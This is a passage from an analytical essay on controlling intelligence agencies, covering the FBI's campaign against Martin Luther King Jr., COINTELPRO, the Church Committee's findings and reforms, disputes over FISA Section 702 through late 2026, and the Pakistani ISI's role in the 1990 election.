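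The case for Communist influence was weak even by the Bureau's own account. William Sullivan's intelligence division gave in to Hoover on this question the day after King's speech at the March on Washington in August 1963. But in its memo, reproduced in APM Reports' *Other FBI files*, the division admitted that nobody had a "yardstick" that could accurately measure such influence. It also called the speech "demagogic" and ranked King far above other Black leaders. An essay in The New York Review of Books suggests several motives for Hoover, including anger at King's criticism of the FBI and dislike of his growing success.

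In October 1963 Robert Kennedy authorised the FBI to wiretap the telephones at King's home and the SCLC's offices. The rules required the attorney general's personal approval, so the official responsible made the decision, however bad it was. Kennedy also received information from a tap on King, some of it political. He was not required to review the decision later. Nicholas Katzenbach, his successor, told the Church Committee that the Justice Department had no procedure for following up on its approvals until March 1965, when he began to require a new approval every six months.

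The FBI also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms. A microphone picks up whatever people say or do in a room, not just their telephone calls, yet the Church Committee found that microphones were exempt from the approval procedure for wiretaps. A 1954 memo from the attorney general had left their use in national security cases largely to the Bureau's discretion. Garrow (2019) identifies Sullivan, not Kennedy, as the main decision-maker on the microphones. A court later ordered the National Archives to keep the recordings sealed until 31 January 2027, so historians have had to work from the FBI's written summaries.

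Kennedy's approval of the wiretaps did not cover what the Bureau did with the material, either. The Church Committee's *Book III* dates the FBI's plan to discredit King to 23 December 1963, about two months after Kennedy's decision. Sullivan proposed promoting another Black leader in King's place, and in 1964 headquarters ordered field offices to step up their efforts against King. That November Hoover attacked King at a press conference, and on the 21st the Bureau mailed King the hotel recording with its threatening note. It also tried to leak recordings to reporters. Roy Wilkins of the NAACP and other civil rights leaders went to the FBI about the matter, and King met Hoover on 1 December. So some reporters and civil rights leaders knew part of the story in 1964, a decade before the public did.

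The meeting produced only a public truce. *Book III* traces major efforts to discredit King from 1965 until his death. The FBI worked with clergy, including Elder Lightfoot Solomon Michaux, a Black minister and broadcaster whose role is the subject of *Bureau Clergyman* (2018). A newspaper clipping in the FBI's own files mentions approaches to two Catholic cardinals, Cody and Spellman. After King turned against the Vietnam War, agents also drafted questions for a friendly reporter to ask him, according to APM Reports. In March 1968, a month before King was murdered, headquarters told 41 field offices to prevent the rise of a Black "messiah" and named King as a candidate.

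The Church Committee found that the attempt to destroy King "violated the law and fundamental human decency". Hoover sent the attorney general three memoranda about microphones and King, which the FBI later gave to Senate investigators. The earliest is from May 1965, half a year after the Bureau mailed the recording.

Much of the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. was not officially part of COINTELPRO. The Bureau recorded actions against him as "investigation", even when they clearly were not. An inspector who read every COINTELPRO file would therefore still have missed much of the FBI's worst conduct.

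### What the Bureau told outsiders

Headquarters instructed field offices that "under no circumstances" should anyone outside the Bureau learn of the Black nationalist programme. But when the Church Committee asked who had known about COINTELPRO, the Bureau produced several letters and briefing papers, with widely varying contents, to show that it had informed its superiors.

| Date | Recipients | What Hoover disclosed | Recorded response |
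|---|---|---|---|
| May 1958 | Attorney General Rogers and an aide to President Eisenhower | A programme to promote "disruption" in the Communist Party through informants and anonymous mail | None |
| November 1958 | The Cabinet | Much the same, plus tax investigations of party officials | None |
| January 1961 | Robert Kennedy, Dean Rusk and Byron White, shortly before they took office | One relevant paragraph in a five-page memo, on a "program of counterattack" | None |
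| September 1965 | Attorney General Katzenbach and an aide to President Johnson | The FBI was "seizing every opportunity to disrupt" the Klan; the example was a report to an insurance company about a kickback scheme | Katzenbach praised the FBI's informants and did not mention disruption |
| December 1967 | Attorney General Clark | Ten pages on the Klan, including a remark about "provoking scandal" through informants | None; Clark did not remember the letter |
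| September 1969 | Attorney General Mitchell | Efforts to split and "neutralize" the Klan | None |

Anyone who read the 1958 letters carefully would have seen that the FBI was doing more than investigating. The later letters about the Klan are much easier to misread, since any good investigation disrupts a criminal group. Katzenbach testified that he never heard the term COINTELPRO while he was attorney general, and asked why the FBI would have sought approval from men who would have condemned its methods. He had an interest in saying so, and the Bureau had an interest in spreading the blame.

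The strongest evidence that outsiders knew about COINTELPRO is the set of papers Hoover had for secret, off-the-record testimony to the House Appropriations Subcommittee in seven different years. The most explicit, from 1962, describes "disruptive techniques and psychological warfare" against the Communist Party, including getting its meeting halls cancelled and packing its audiences with opponents. If Hoover read this out, the members knew a good deal about that programme and let it continue. But it is unclear whether he did, because nobody kept a transcript and the Bureau could not explain why some passages were underlined and others crossed out.

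FBI officials also claimed to have briefed people orally. Cartha DeLoach, a senior aide to Hoover, "distinctly" recalled telling Attorney General Ramsey Clark about COINTELPRO in general terms, but Clark flatly denied it. Hoover and DeLoach habitually wrote memos after such conversations, but the Bureau could not find one about this conversation.

Even if every disputed briefing took place as the FBI said, no document shows that anyone outside the FBI learned of the Socialist Workers, Black nationalist or New Left programmes. The documents about the Communist Party and Klan programmes omit the techniques that put people's safety, marriages or jobs at risk. There is also no record of any recipient asking to know more, and the FBI treated their silence as permission.

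One victim did complain to the authorities. In 1967 the Bureau forged a letter from a fictitious Klan disciplinary committee suspending Robert Shelton, the Klan's "Imperial Wizard". Shelton reported the forgery to a postal inspector and to the FBI, which told him that the matter was outside its jurisdiction. The Post Office passed the complaint up to the Justice Department's Criminal Division. An FBI agent visited the postal authorities to find out what they planned to do, without mentioning that the Bureau had written the letter. The postal authorities thought it was an internal Klan quarrel and did not investigate, and apparently the Justice Department didn't either. Shelton's complaint was a fire alarm in the sense discussed earlier, and it reached the department responsible for the FBI, but the officials who received it did not realize that it concerned the FBI's own conduct.

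### The burglary at Media

On the night of 8 March 1971, burglars stole documents from a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and newspapers then published them. Some carried the heading "COINTELPRO", a word nobody outside the Bureau recognised. On 27 April the Bureau ended all the COINTELPRO programmes still running, for what it called "security reasons".

Carl Stern, a reporter for NBC, wanted to know what "COINTELPRO" meant. He requested the relevant documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get them, and the Justice Department released some in late 1973. William Saxbe then became the first attorney general to order a review.

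COINTELPRO became public because private citizens stole FBI documents, newspapers were willing to print them, and a law let a journalist sue for more. No minister, committee or inspector uncovered it. The documents existed because FBI headquarters insisted on approving everything in writing.

The review that Saxbe ordered shows how hard it was to check the Bureau even after COINTELPRO became public. Henry Petersen, who led the review, put both Justice Department lawyers and FBI agents on his committee. The lawyers worked from summaries that the Bureau had written without the targets' names, and they could compare only a sample with the originals. Petersen twice asked the FBI for evidence that outsiders had known about COINTELPRO, and both times it told him there was none. The FBI found the letters in the table above as his report was about to go to press.

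Petersen's committee called some actions "abhorrent in a free society" but advised against a criminal investigation. One of its reasons, a weak one, was that Hoover had personally approved each programme. Another was that the interference with free speech had been "insubstantial". The Church Committee objected that the reviewers had reached this conclusion by splitting the actions into small categories. Poison-pen letters meant to break up marriages, for example, might make up only 1 percent of the actions and so look minor, even though they were a serious matter for the couples targeted.

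COINTELPRO may not have stopped in 1971. The order that officially ended it let agents propose similar actions in "exceptional circumstances" and file them under individual cases. The Bureau first told the Senate investigators that it had found no later examples. It then found two, and the investigators found a third. Someone would have had to search every Bureau case file to rule out others.

### Who was responsible

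The FBI decided on COINTELPRO, with Hoover's approval. Clarence Kelley, who became director in 1973, said that its employees had done what they felt the president, the attorney general, Congress and the public expected of them. This defence has some merit for the programmes against the Communist Party and the Klan, since officials had at least some notice of them and nobody objected. It is much weaker for the other three programmes. If the Bureau believed that its superiors wanted Black student groups and antiwar professors disrupted, it could have told the attorney general in private without alerting the targets. In King's case, the attorney general approved the wiretaps, but the plan to destroy King was the Bureau's own.

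The FBI's training for intelligence agents included an hour on COINTELPRO, so most of them must have known something about it, yet it was burglars who exposed it.

Attorneys general had the legal authority to stop the programmes. But Clark testified that he had been too busy to know what the Bureau was doing, and Katzenbach testified that political reality would have prevented him from stopping it. By these accounts, Clark's inattention kept the chance of discovery low in the inequality given at the start, and Katzenbach's inability to act kept the penalty low. The burglary changed only the chance of discovery. The Bureau shut COINTELPRO down within eight weeks of it, although no leader had threatened to punish anyone for the programme.

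## What the Church Committee found, and how its remedies have held

The burglary at Media revealed COINTELPRO's name and a few of its documents, but it took a Senate inquiry to establish the extent of domestic spying. In January 1975, a month after the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on antiwar protesters at home, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create the Church Committee. The Senate asked the committee to determine whether intelligence activities threatened the rights of American citizens and to investigate specific charges, including mail opening, break-ins and the Huston plan of 1970.

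The committee had eleven members, six Democrats and five Republicans, and a staff of about 150. They interviewed some 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents. No earlier congressional inquiry had seen so much of the agencies' secret work, but this one still depended on the agencies to find and hand over the files. The committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* has a section on the obstacles its investigators met. The Ford administration also tried to keep some findings secret. It objected when Frank Church, the chairman, prepared to reveal that the NSA had been collecting private telegrams, but he read out the account anyway. A parallel House committee under Otis Pike fought harder over documents, and the House then voted to keep that committee's report secret.

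### Scale and yield

The Church Committee found domestic spying at the FBI, the CIA, the NSA, the Army and even the Internal Revenue Service, which collects taxes.

| Agency | Activity | Years | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Domestic intelligence files at headquarters | Up to 1975 | Over 500,000, of which 65,000 date from 1972 alone |
| FBI | Opening first-class letters | 1940–1966 | At least 130,000 |
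| CIA | Opening first-class letters | 1953–1973 | Nearly 250,000, with a computer index of almost 1.5 million names |
| CIA | Operation CHAOS, on domestic dissent | 1967–1973 | About 300,000 people indexed and separate files on some 7,200 Americans |
| NSA and its forerunners | Copying telegrams that entered, left or crossed the country | 1947–1975 | Millions, from three telegraph companies |
| Army | Intelligence files on Americans | Mid-1960s–1971 | An estimated 100,000 people |
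| Internal Revenue Service | Intelligence files on people and groups | 1969–1973 | More than 11,000 |

The number of FBI files understates how many people the Bureau watched, because a typical file covered more than one person or group. The CIA's mail programme was so indiscriminate that it intercepted a letter to Richard Nixon while he was running for president in 1968. Army agents attended a Halloween party for primary school children in Washington because they suspected a local "dissident" might be there.

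Most of these programmes started with narrower aims. Tom Charles Huston, the White House aide for whom the Huston plan is named, told the committee that officials begin by targeting someone carrying a bomb, move on to someone carrying a picket sign, and end up with someone whose bumper sticker supports the opposing candidate.

The programmes found very little for their size. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, studied the FBI's domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974. It estimated that 1.3 percent of some 17,528 investigations, or roughly 230, led to a prosecution and conviction. The Bureau learned of any activity in advance, legal or illegal, in only about 2 percent of them. The auditors found fourteen such instances, and most concerned essentially nonviolent speeches, meetings or demonstrations.

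The FBI replied that judging it by its investigations of individuals was unfair, because its work on groups might be more productive. The auditors answered that they had looked at enough files on organisations to see that those investigations rarely gave warning of violence either. Convictions are a poor measure of preventive work, since a plot that agents break up early may never reach court, but the figure for advance knowledge is harder to dismiss.

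Some investigations prevented serious violence. Informants reported a plan to ambush police officers and another to dynamite two city blocks. A routine check of FBI files for the names of people seeking press passes to a foreign leader's visit led to the discovery of a plot to kill him. The Church Committee considered such work valuable and wanted it to continue. It objected to the broad sweeps, which could mislead the government as well as waste effort. In one case, FBI reports to the president included rumours that New Haven's police chief recognised as ones his own department had dismissed. Federal troops took up positions near the city because of those reports.

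### A double verdict on control

In the summer of 1975, Church suggested that the CIA might have behaved like a "rogue elephant". Pike's committee concluded instead that the CIA had been utterly responsive to the president. The Church Committee ultimately found a "clear and sustained failure" by presidents, attorneys general and Congress to control the agencies, and an equally clear failure by the agencies to inform their superiors and obey them.

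The two failures made each other worse. Senior officials gave the agencies vague mandates, or demanded quick results, without saying what was off limits. The agencies then disclosed their less questionable activities and kept quiet about the rest. The CIA could therefore say that nobody had forbidden it to open mail, and an attorney general who never asked about the practice could say he hadn't been told.

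CIA officials knew that opening mail was illegal but, according to the committee, worried instead about the "flap potential", meaning the trouble that exposure would cause. This is close to the calculation in the inequality at the start, with the law mattering only because it might make exposure more damaging. Others apparently made no such calculation. William Sullivan testified that he had never heard anyone at the FBI ask whether a course of action was lawful or moral, and George Moore testified much the same about COINTELPRO.

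### The Huston plan

In June 1970 Nixon told the heads of the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency that he wanted better intelligence on violent protest. In a joint report, they offered him ways to loosen the restraints on wiretaps, break-ins, mail opening and campus informants.

According to the Church Committee, the report that Hoover and the CIA's director, Richard Helms, signed for Nixon correctly described mail opening as illegal but included the lie that it had stopped. The report proposed resuming the practice because the results would be useful. At the time, the CIA was still opening letters, and the FBI was still receiving copies.

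Huston's testimony that nobody had objected to mail opening or burglary as illegal was not quite accurate. Hoover added footnotes to the report opposing most of the changes, and in the one on mail opening he called the practice clearly illegal. He also warned that someone in the Post Office would probably tell the press. Fear of exposure was probably his real reason, since he was accepting copies of letters the CIA had opened.

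Nixon approved the plan in July. Hoover took his objections to Attorney General John Mitchell, who had not known about the plan, and Mitchell took them to Nixon. Nixon withdrew his approval five days after giving it, but the CIA kept opening letters until 1973.

Neither of Nixon's decisions affected the mail programme, because the CIA had been running it without asking him and the people responsible had told him it was already over. Yet the agencies did not need to deceive him, since he was evidently willing to allow it. Perhaps the directors deceived him because they did not want to put nearly two decades of crime in writing. A remark by James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief, may be closer to the real attitude. He told the committee's staff that it was inconceivable for a secret intelligence service to have to obey all of the government's overt orders, but withdrew the remark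 when senators asked him about it in public.

Hoover's role makes it harder to say whether autonomy or capture is the greater danger. A president tried to use the agencies for illegal surveillance, and Hoover, the official least under presidential control, stopped him. He did so partly to protect the Bureau, and the law would not have required his successor to do the same.

### The remedies and the senators who disagreed

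The Church Committee asked for clear legal standards and stronger oversight because it did not think exposing the abuses would be enough to prevent new ones. It also wanted the FBI to investigate conduct rather than ideas, as Stone had wanted in 1924.

The Church Committee's members disagreed about the details, and the list of contents for its volume on Americans' rights includes additional views by six of them. John Tower, the vice chairman, and Barry Goldwater refused to sign the final report because they thought its proposals would weaken the agencies against real enemies. Howard Baker accepted that the abuses were serious but worried about overcorrection. Philip Hart, whose family had warned him about the FBI for years, thought the proposed rules would leave the bureau too much discretion at home. Tower and Goldwater had a point about the danger, since the FBI attributed 89 bombings to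 terrorists in 1975, but the broad surveillance the committee wanted to end had done little to predict such attacks.

The first remedy came from the executive branch. In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines to replace the vague idea of "subversion" that Hoover had relied on. For a full domestic security investigation, agents now needed specific facts suggesting that a person or group was, or might be, involved in violence that broke federal law. Justice Department lawyers had to review these cases. The number of open investigations fell from thousands to hundreds within months. But Levi's guidelines shared a flaw with Stone's rule in that later attorneys general could change them, and they did so in 1983, 2002 and 2008. Under the 2008 version, agents can open an "assessment" without facts pointing to wrongdoing, as long as they have an authorised purpose.

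Congress also reformed its own oversight of intelligence. Before 1976, a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees had handled it alongside their other work, often without asking many questions. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee that year and the House followed in 1977, giving each chamber members and staff whose job was to know what the agencies were doing. Congress also imposed reporting duties. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 required the president to approve covert action abroad personally and to tell Congress about it, which made it harder for him to deny knowledge later. A 1980 law required agencies to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about failures and illegal activities.

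Before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, the FBI needed the attorney general's approval to wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, and it often went ahead without it. The act required the government to show a special court probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. This was an improvement, but it had a drawback that Tower and Goldwater might have predicted. The procedures officials built around the act helped to stop FBI intelligence agents and criminal investigators from sharing information before September 2001. The 9/11 Commission blamed this partly on officials who had misunderstood the rules.

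Inspectors general were the last of the remedies to arrive. The FBI's own inspectors had checked whether COINTELPRO was efficient, not whether it was legal, and they answered to Hoover. Congress left the CIA out of the Inspector General Act of 1978. In 1989, after the secret Nicaragua operation, it gave the agency an independent inspector general, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The Justice Department's inspector general could not freely investigate the FBI until 2001.

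### The NSA's telephone records

In 2001, on President Bush's authority, the NSA began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers called each other, when and for how long, but not what people said. From 2006, the surveillance court approved the collection under a law about business records.

At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and then "not wittingly." Wyden's staff had sent Clapper the question the day before, and Wyden knew from his seat on the intelligence committee that the answer was untrue. But he could not correct it in public because the collection programme was classified.

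Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the programme that June by giving journalists one of the court's orders. The formal checks then worked fairly quickly. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog that Congress created after the September 2001 attacks, concluded in January 2014 that the programme had no adequate legal basis. It also found no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference. A federal appeals court ruled the collection unlawful in May 2015, and Congress ended it the following month.

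The check that mattered was Snowden's leak, which came twelve years after the collection began. The NSA had to give up the programme. Clapper apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer and kept his job until 2017, while prosecutors charged Snowden with espionage.

Two presidents had approved the collection, and the court and the intelligence committees knew about it, so the NSA was not simply acting on its own. In 2009, after the Justice Department reported violations, the court found that the NSA had broken the court's rules. But the judges had heard only the government's side, and legislators who objected could not tell voters what they objected to.

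### The CIA's search of Senate computers

In the second case, an agency interfered with its overseers. From 2009, staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The CIA made them work on its premises and on computers it supplied, using a section of the network that its officers were not supposed to access. The staff found a draft internal CIA review that supported some of their criticisms. The CIA suspected that they were not supposed to have it, and in January 2014 its officers searched the staff's section of the network.

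Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, made the search public in a speech to the Senate that March. The CIA's director, John Brennan, denied that the agency had hacked the committee. A CIA lawyer had already asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting Senate staff. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and that three of them had not been candid when he interviewed them. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders.

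In this case, the committee created in 1976 and the inspector general's office created in 1989 did what reformers had hoped, in about six months. But there was almost no penalty, as the Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone and a review panel that Brennan appointed recommended no discipline.

Stanley (2017), in *Do U.S. Politicians Need to Fear Our Intelligence Agencies?*, gives a possible reason why presidents go easy on the CIA. He cites New York Times reports from 2009 that Barack Obama was reluctant to investigate torture under his predecessor, partly because he worried about morale at the CIA and his own relationship with it. Those reports relied on interviews with White House officials and concerned a different decision, so they do not explain what happened in 2014. But they suggest that a president may see the agency's anger as a reason not to punish it, as Feaver's theory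 predicts.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The surveillance court approves the programme for up to a year at a time. As Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* explains, the court checks whether the government's procedures are "reasonably designed" to limit collection to people outside the country. Officials then send orders to communications companies. Officials chose an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

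When a target writes to an American, the American's messages are stored in the same database as the target's. FBI agents can then search that database for the American's name or email address without asking a judge.

Agents often broke their own rules when they searched. According to *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a pseudonymous newsletter by Locke Step, a surveillance court opinion from April 2022 reported more than 278,000 improper searches, and the government published the opinion a year later. Agents had searched for people arrested during the 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd, for suspects in the Capitol riot of January 2021, and for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

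Government auditors and the court found these violations without relying on a burglary or a leak, which counts in the remedies' favour. But the public learned about the searches on protesters three years late. The consequences were mostly new rules. The FBI changed its software and approval procedures, and Congress wrote some of the changes into law in 2024.

The FBI's count of its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The intelligence director's office said the number had "slightly increased", but it rose by about a third. Goitein (2026) warned Congress that the FBI had failed to track some of its searches, so the true number may be much higher. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics disagree about what the figures show.

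Critics want agents to get a warrant before they search foreign intelligence for an American's messages. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law replies that calling these searches "warrantless" is misleading, since the law requires no warrant for foreign intelligence of this kind. Courts have not all agreed. A federal judge in Brooklyn ruled that the FBI's searches for one resident's messages violated the Constitution, though she let prosecutors use the evidence.

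Locke Step makes a good practical argument for warrants, which is that applying for one creates a record overseers can check later. Under the older part of FISA, the FBI had to apply to a judge to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The applications contained seventeen significant errors and omissions, and the judges missed them. But an inspector general later found them by checking the sworn statements against the evidence, and an FBI lawyer who had altered an email pleaded guilty. A database search leaves only a log entry, so requiring a warrant for one would help overseers even if judges approved nearly every request.

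Stronger detection alone may not change an agency's behaviour. Suppose overseers of the invented agency now catch it four times out of five, but the average penalty has dropped from 40 to 5. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 5 = 4, still less than the net gain of 6, so the agency opens the mail. Real agencies that are caught may lose the programme and some public trust, even when nobody loses a job. No one has shown that the FBI has run anything like its campaign against Martin Luther King since the reforms. The remedies may have worked best against that kind of deliberate covert action, though conduct that stayed hidden would not appear in the record.

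### Oversight in late 2026

Congress has always put an expiry date on Section 702, which forces a debate every few years. On 29 April 2026 the House voted 235 to 191 to extend the law to 2029, with monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats then opposed any extension because Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, to oversee the intelligence agencies. The law lapsed on 12 June.

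Collection continued after the lapse because the surveillance court had approved another year of it in March, until 17 March 2027. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, points out that Congress had deliberately allowed surveillance to continue in this situation. In November Jay Clayton, by then the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies began to refuse orders. Refusing to renew the law is a weaker threat than it looks, because its main effect comes nine months later.

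Both sides are now arguing over timing. Democrats won Congress in November's elections and take over in January. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Clayton and the CIA's director asked the outgoing Congress to renew the law before then. Jim Himes, the Democrat who expects to lead the House Intelligence Committee, gave Republicans the same advice. Congress could add Section 702 to the yearly defence bill, which it nearly always passes. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) argues that this would avoid an open debate and vote on reforms. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill in early December.

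Himes defended the programme in a statement quoted in EPIC's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026), saying that Congress made 56 reforms in 2024 and that there had been "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since. The article responds that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, one of the bodies most likely to find such evidence, has barely functioned since January 2025. Trump removed its three Democrats that month, leaving one Republican, and the board needs three members to open new projects. It was preparing a report on FISA at the time, according to WTOP's *Federal judge blocks Trump's firing of two Democratic members* (2025).

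Two of the dismissed members sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who in 2009 had found the NSA breaking the surveillance court's rules, ruled for them. If the president could dismiss members at will, he wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee". An appeals court suspended his ruling that July. The D.C. Circuit (2025) reasoned that wrongly shielding a president's appointees from his oversight cuts a link between the people and the president they elected. Walker makes the same argument about the FBI, but the board's job is to check the executive branch, so the power to dismiss its members gives a president little control over the agencies and mostly protects him from embarrassment.

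The members' chances have probably worsened since. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that presidents can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. TPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes the chief justice as saying that the president must be able to remove subordinates who exercise his power. Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (2026) reports that the board members' lawyer told the appeals court in November that Congress had shown it wanted the board independent by moving it out of the president's executive office.

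Inspectors general have also lost some of their job security. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen of them at once, including the one for the Defense Department, which contains the NSA, without giving Congress the thirty days' notice that the law requires. The Justice Department's inspector general, who covers the FBI, kept his post. In September 2025 a federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, partly because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again.

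## Pakistan's ISI, an agency that answers to the army

Unlike the American presidents who chose not to dismiss Hoover, Pakistan's prime ministers have replaced the head of Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI) several times, but they gained little by doing so. The ISI spies abroad, carries out covert action and interferes in politics at home. It formally answers to the prime minister, but most of its officers come from the army, which decides their careers, and in practice the agency follows the army chief.

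### From a small office to the Afghan war

The army's deputy chief of staff set up the ISI in July 1948, when the first war with India over Kashmir had shown that the three armed services needed someone to coordinate their intelligence. According to a history of Pakistan's agencies by Muhammad Ismail Khan, it began as a small organisation under army headquarters and reported to the commander-in-chief.

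General Ayub Khan seized power in 1958 and turned the intelligence agencies mostly to domestic spying, particularly on opposition politicians. Ismail Khan thinks this distracted them from foreign threats. In the 1965 war with India, the ISI could not locate an Indian armoured division. The next military ruler, Yahya Khan, tried and failed to use the ISI to infiltrate Bengali politics in what was then East Pakistan.

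Civilians also wanted the ISI's help. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who governed from 1971 to 1977, reportedly created a "political cell" inside it in 1975. He also built up a paramilitary Federal Security Force so that he would depend less on soldiers. He had chosen General Zia-ul-Haq as army chief partly on the advice of his ISI director, but Zia overthrew him in 1977, and Bhutto was hanged two years later. Zia disbanded the Federal Security Force but kept the ISI director.

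The ISI became powerful during the war against the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan in the 1980s. The CIA and Saudi Arabia paid for much of the Afghan resistance, and the ISI passed on the money and weapons and was rarely questioned about it. The writer Shuja Nawaz, quoted by Ismail Khan, says this gave the agency "financial autonomy of sorts" and a permanent role in foreign policy. A legislature can't threaten to cut money that foreign governments provide. By 2009 the ISI reportedly employed more than 10,000 people, not counting informants.

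### Two chains of command

The ISI is harder for a prime minister to control because many of its officers depend on the army for their careers. Mirza Aslam Beg, a former army chief, told the Supreme Court in 1997 that only 7 or 8 percent of the ISI's staff were civilians, and that the army supplied the largest share of the rest. The director is usually a serving lieutenant general. A colonel on the ISI's staff who pleases the prime minister but angers the army chief still needs the army for his next post and promotion, so the penalties that matter to him in the inequality at the start are the army's.

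The agency's legal status is also unclear, which has made it harder to take to court. In 1999 the ISI interrogated Najam Sethi, a newspaper editor who had accused the government of corruption. The Lahore High Court refused to hear the case because it considered the matter military. The Supreme Court then said that the ISI did not, at first sight, seem to be part of the army, and that the court would have to settle the question before going further.

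By law, the ISI has few powers. Frédéric Grare (2015) points out in *The Challenges of Civilian Control Over Intelligence Agencies in Pakistan* that no law exempts the intelligence agencies from the ordinary courts, and that they can arrest a suspect only through the police, with a magistrate's warrant. In practice, he writes, they have detained people without authority and tortured them. The Supreme Court held more than 70 hearings on Balochistan, a province where many people have disappeared during a separatist conflict. Grare found that none of the court's orders produced tangible results, although the hearings made the disappearances better known.

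### The money before the 1990 election

The best-documented case of political interference began in August 1990, when President Ghulam Ishaq Khan dismissed the elected government of Benazir Bhutto, Zulfikar's daughter. Her party ran against the IJI, an alliance of nine parties, in an election that October. The alliance won, and its leader, Nawaz Sharif, became prime minister.

In June 1996 Bhutto's interior minister read parliament an affidavit by Asad Durrani, the ISI's director at the time of the election. In it, Durrani swore that the agency had helped to distribute money to the IJI's campaign. That month Asghar Khan, a retired air marshal and politician, wrote to the chief justice asking for legal action against Durrani and Beg. The Supreme Court treated his letter as a petition and decided it in October 2012. Business Recorder's *Detailed judgement* (2012) prints the ruling, including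 the statements of most of the main participants.

The men agree on the basic facts. Yunus Habib, an executive of the state-owned Habib Bank, raised 140 million rupees, or about $6.5 million. Officers opened six bank accounts in Karachi, and the money arrived between 16 September and 22 October, two days before the vote. The men disagree about who was responsible, and each man's version favors him.

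| Witness | Who gave the orders | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| Durrani, ISI director | Beg, with the "blessings" of the government; sometimes the president's election cell directly | 60 million rupees to politicians (he later said about 70 million), and the rest mainly to an ISI special fund |
| Beg, army chief | The president's election cell; Beg says he merely knew | Accounts that the ISI ran |
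| Habib, banker | The president and Beg | 140 million through Beg, and further sums through other people |
| Brigadier Hamid Saeed Akhtar, Military Intelligence | Durrani | Politicians, another Military Intelligence office and army headquarters |
| Defence Ministry, in 1997 | Nobody | Nowhere, since the ISI said it had received no money |

Habib swore that he told the president he could not raise that much money legally, and that the president told him to do whatever the national cause required. Beg called this a bundle of lies.

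The Supreme Court found that the president had set up an illegal election cell in his office, and that Beg and Durrani had supported it. It put the amount distributed to politicians at 60 million rupees, and said the whole 140 million belonged to the public. Durrani's list of recipients included Nawaz Sharif, at 3.5 million rupees, but the court said investigators would have to establish who had received money. It rejected the defence of superior orders, reasoning that a president had no authority to order such an operation and officers therefore had no duty to obey him.

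The court also described the generals' conduct as "an act of individuals but not of institutions", which is hard to reconcile with the evidence it had just set out. The individuals were the heads of the army and the ISI. They used serving officers, and by Akhtar's account the unspent money, 67.6 million rupees with interest, ended up at army headquarters. In a private 1994 letter to Benazir Bhutto, Durrani wrote that the army high command had known about the operation, and added that "that is the name that we have to protect".

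Even the agency involved is uncertain. Akhtar and his men belonged to Military Intelligence, the army's intelligence service. Beg insisted that their unit was working under the ISI, but Durrani said it wasn't an ISI formation. Akhtar had commanded an artillery brigade until that July and had no intelligence training. The army evidently moved officers and tasks between these services as it liked.

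The court ordered the government to take action against Beg and Durrani and told the Federal Investigation Agency (FIA) to investigate the politicians. It also abolished any political cell in the ISI, though it could not establish whether one existed. Government lawyers had searched for months without finding the 1975 order that supposedly created the cell, and the Defence Ministry said that no such cell was operating. Durrani told the judges that there was no cell, but that "certain designated persons" might have done political work.

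Herald, a Pakistani magazine, reports that the case then went into "cold storage". The court revived it in 2018, and the FIA's director testified that investigators had traced the money through the accounts. Beg and Durrani tried to overturn the verdict, as ARY News reported, but failed. The FIA then asked the court to drop the case because it could not gather enough evidence for criminal proceedings. Newsweek Pakistan's *The Asghar Khan case still has lessons to teach Pakistan* notes that the generals had confessed, though most of the politicians denied taking anything.

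### Why prime ministers failed to take control

Benazir Bhutto tried the most obvious remedy in 1989, which was to appoint a loyal director. She blamed the ISI's director, Hamid Gul, for plots against her government, and replaced him with Shamsur Rahman Kallue, a retired general who no longer depended on the army for promotion. The army chief began to rely instead on Military Intelligence, which Durrani headed at the time. Kallue's colleagues nicknamed him "No Clue", and the ISI was no use to Bhutto when the president dismissed her in 1990. Durrani then took over the ISI.

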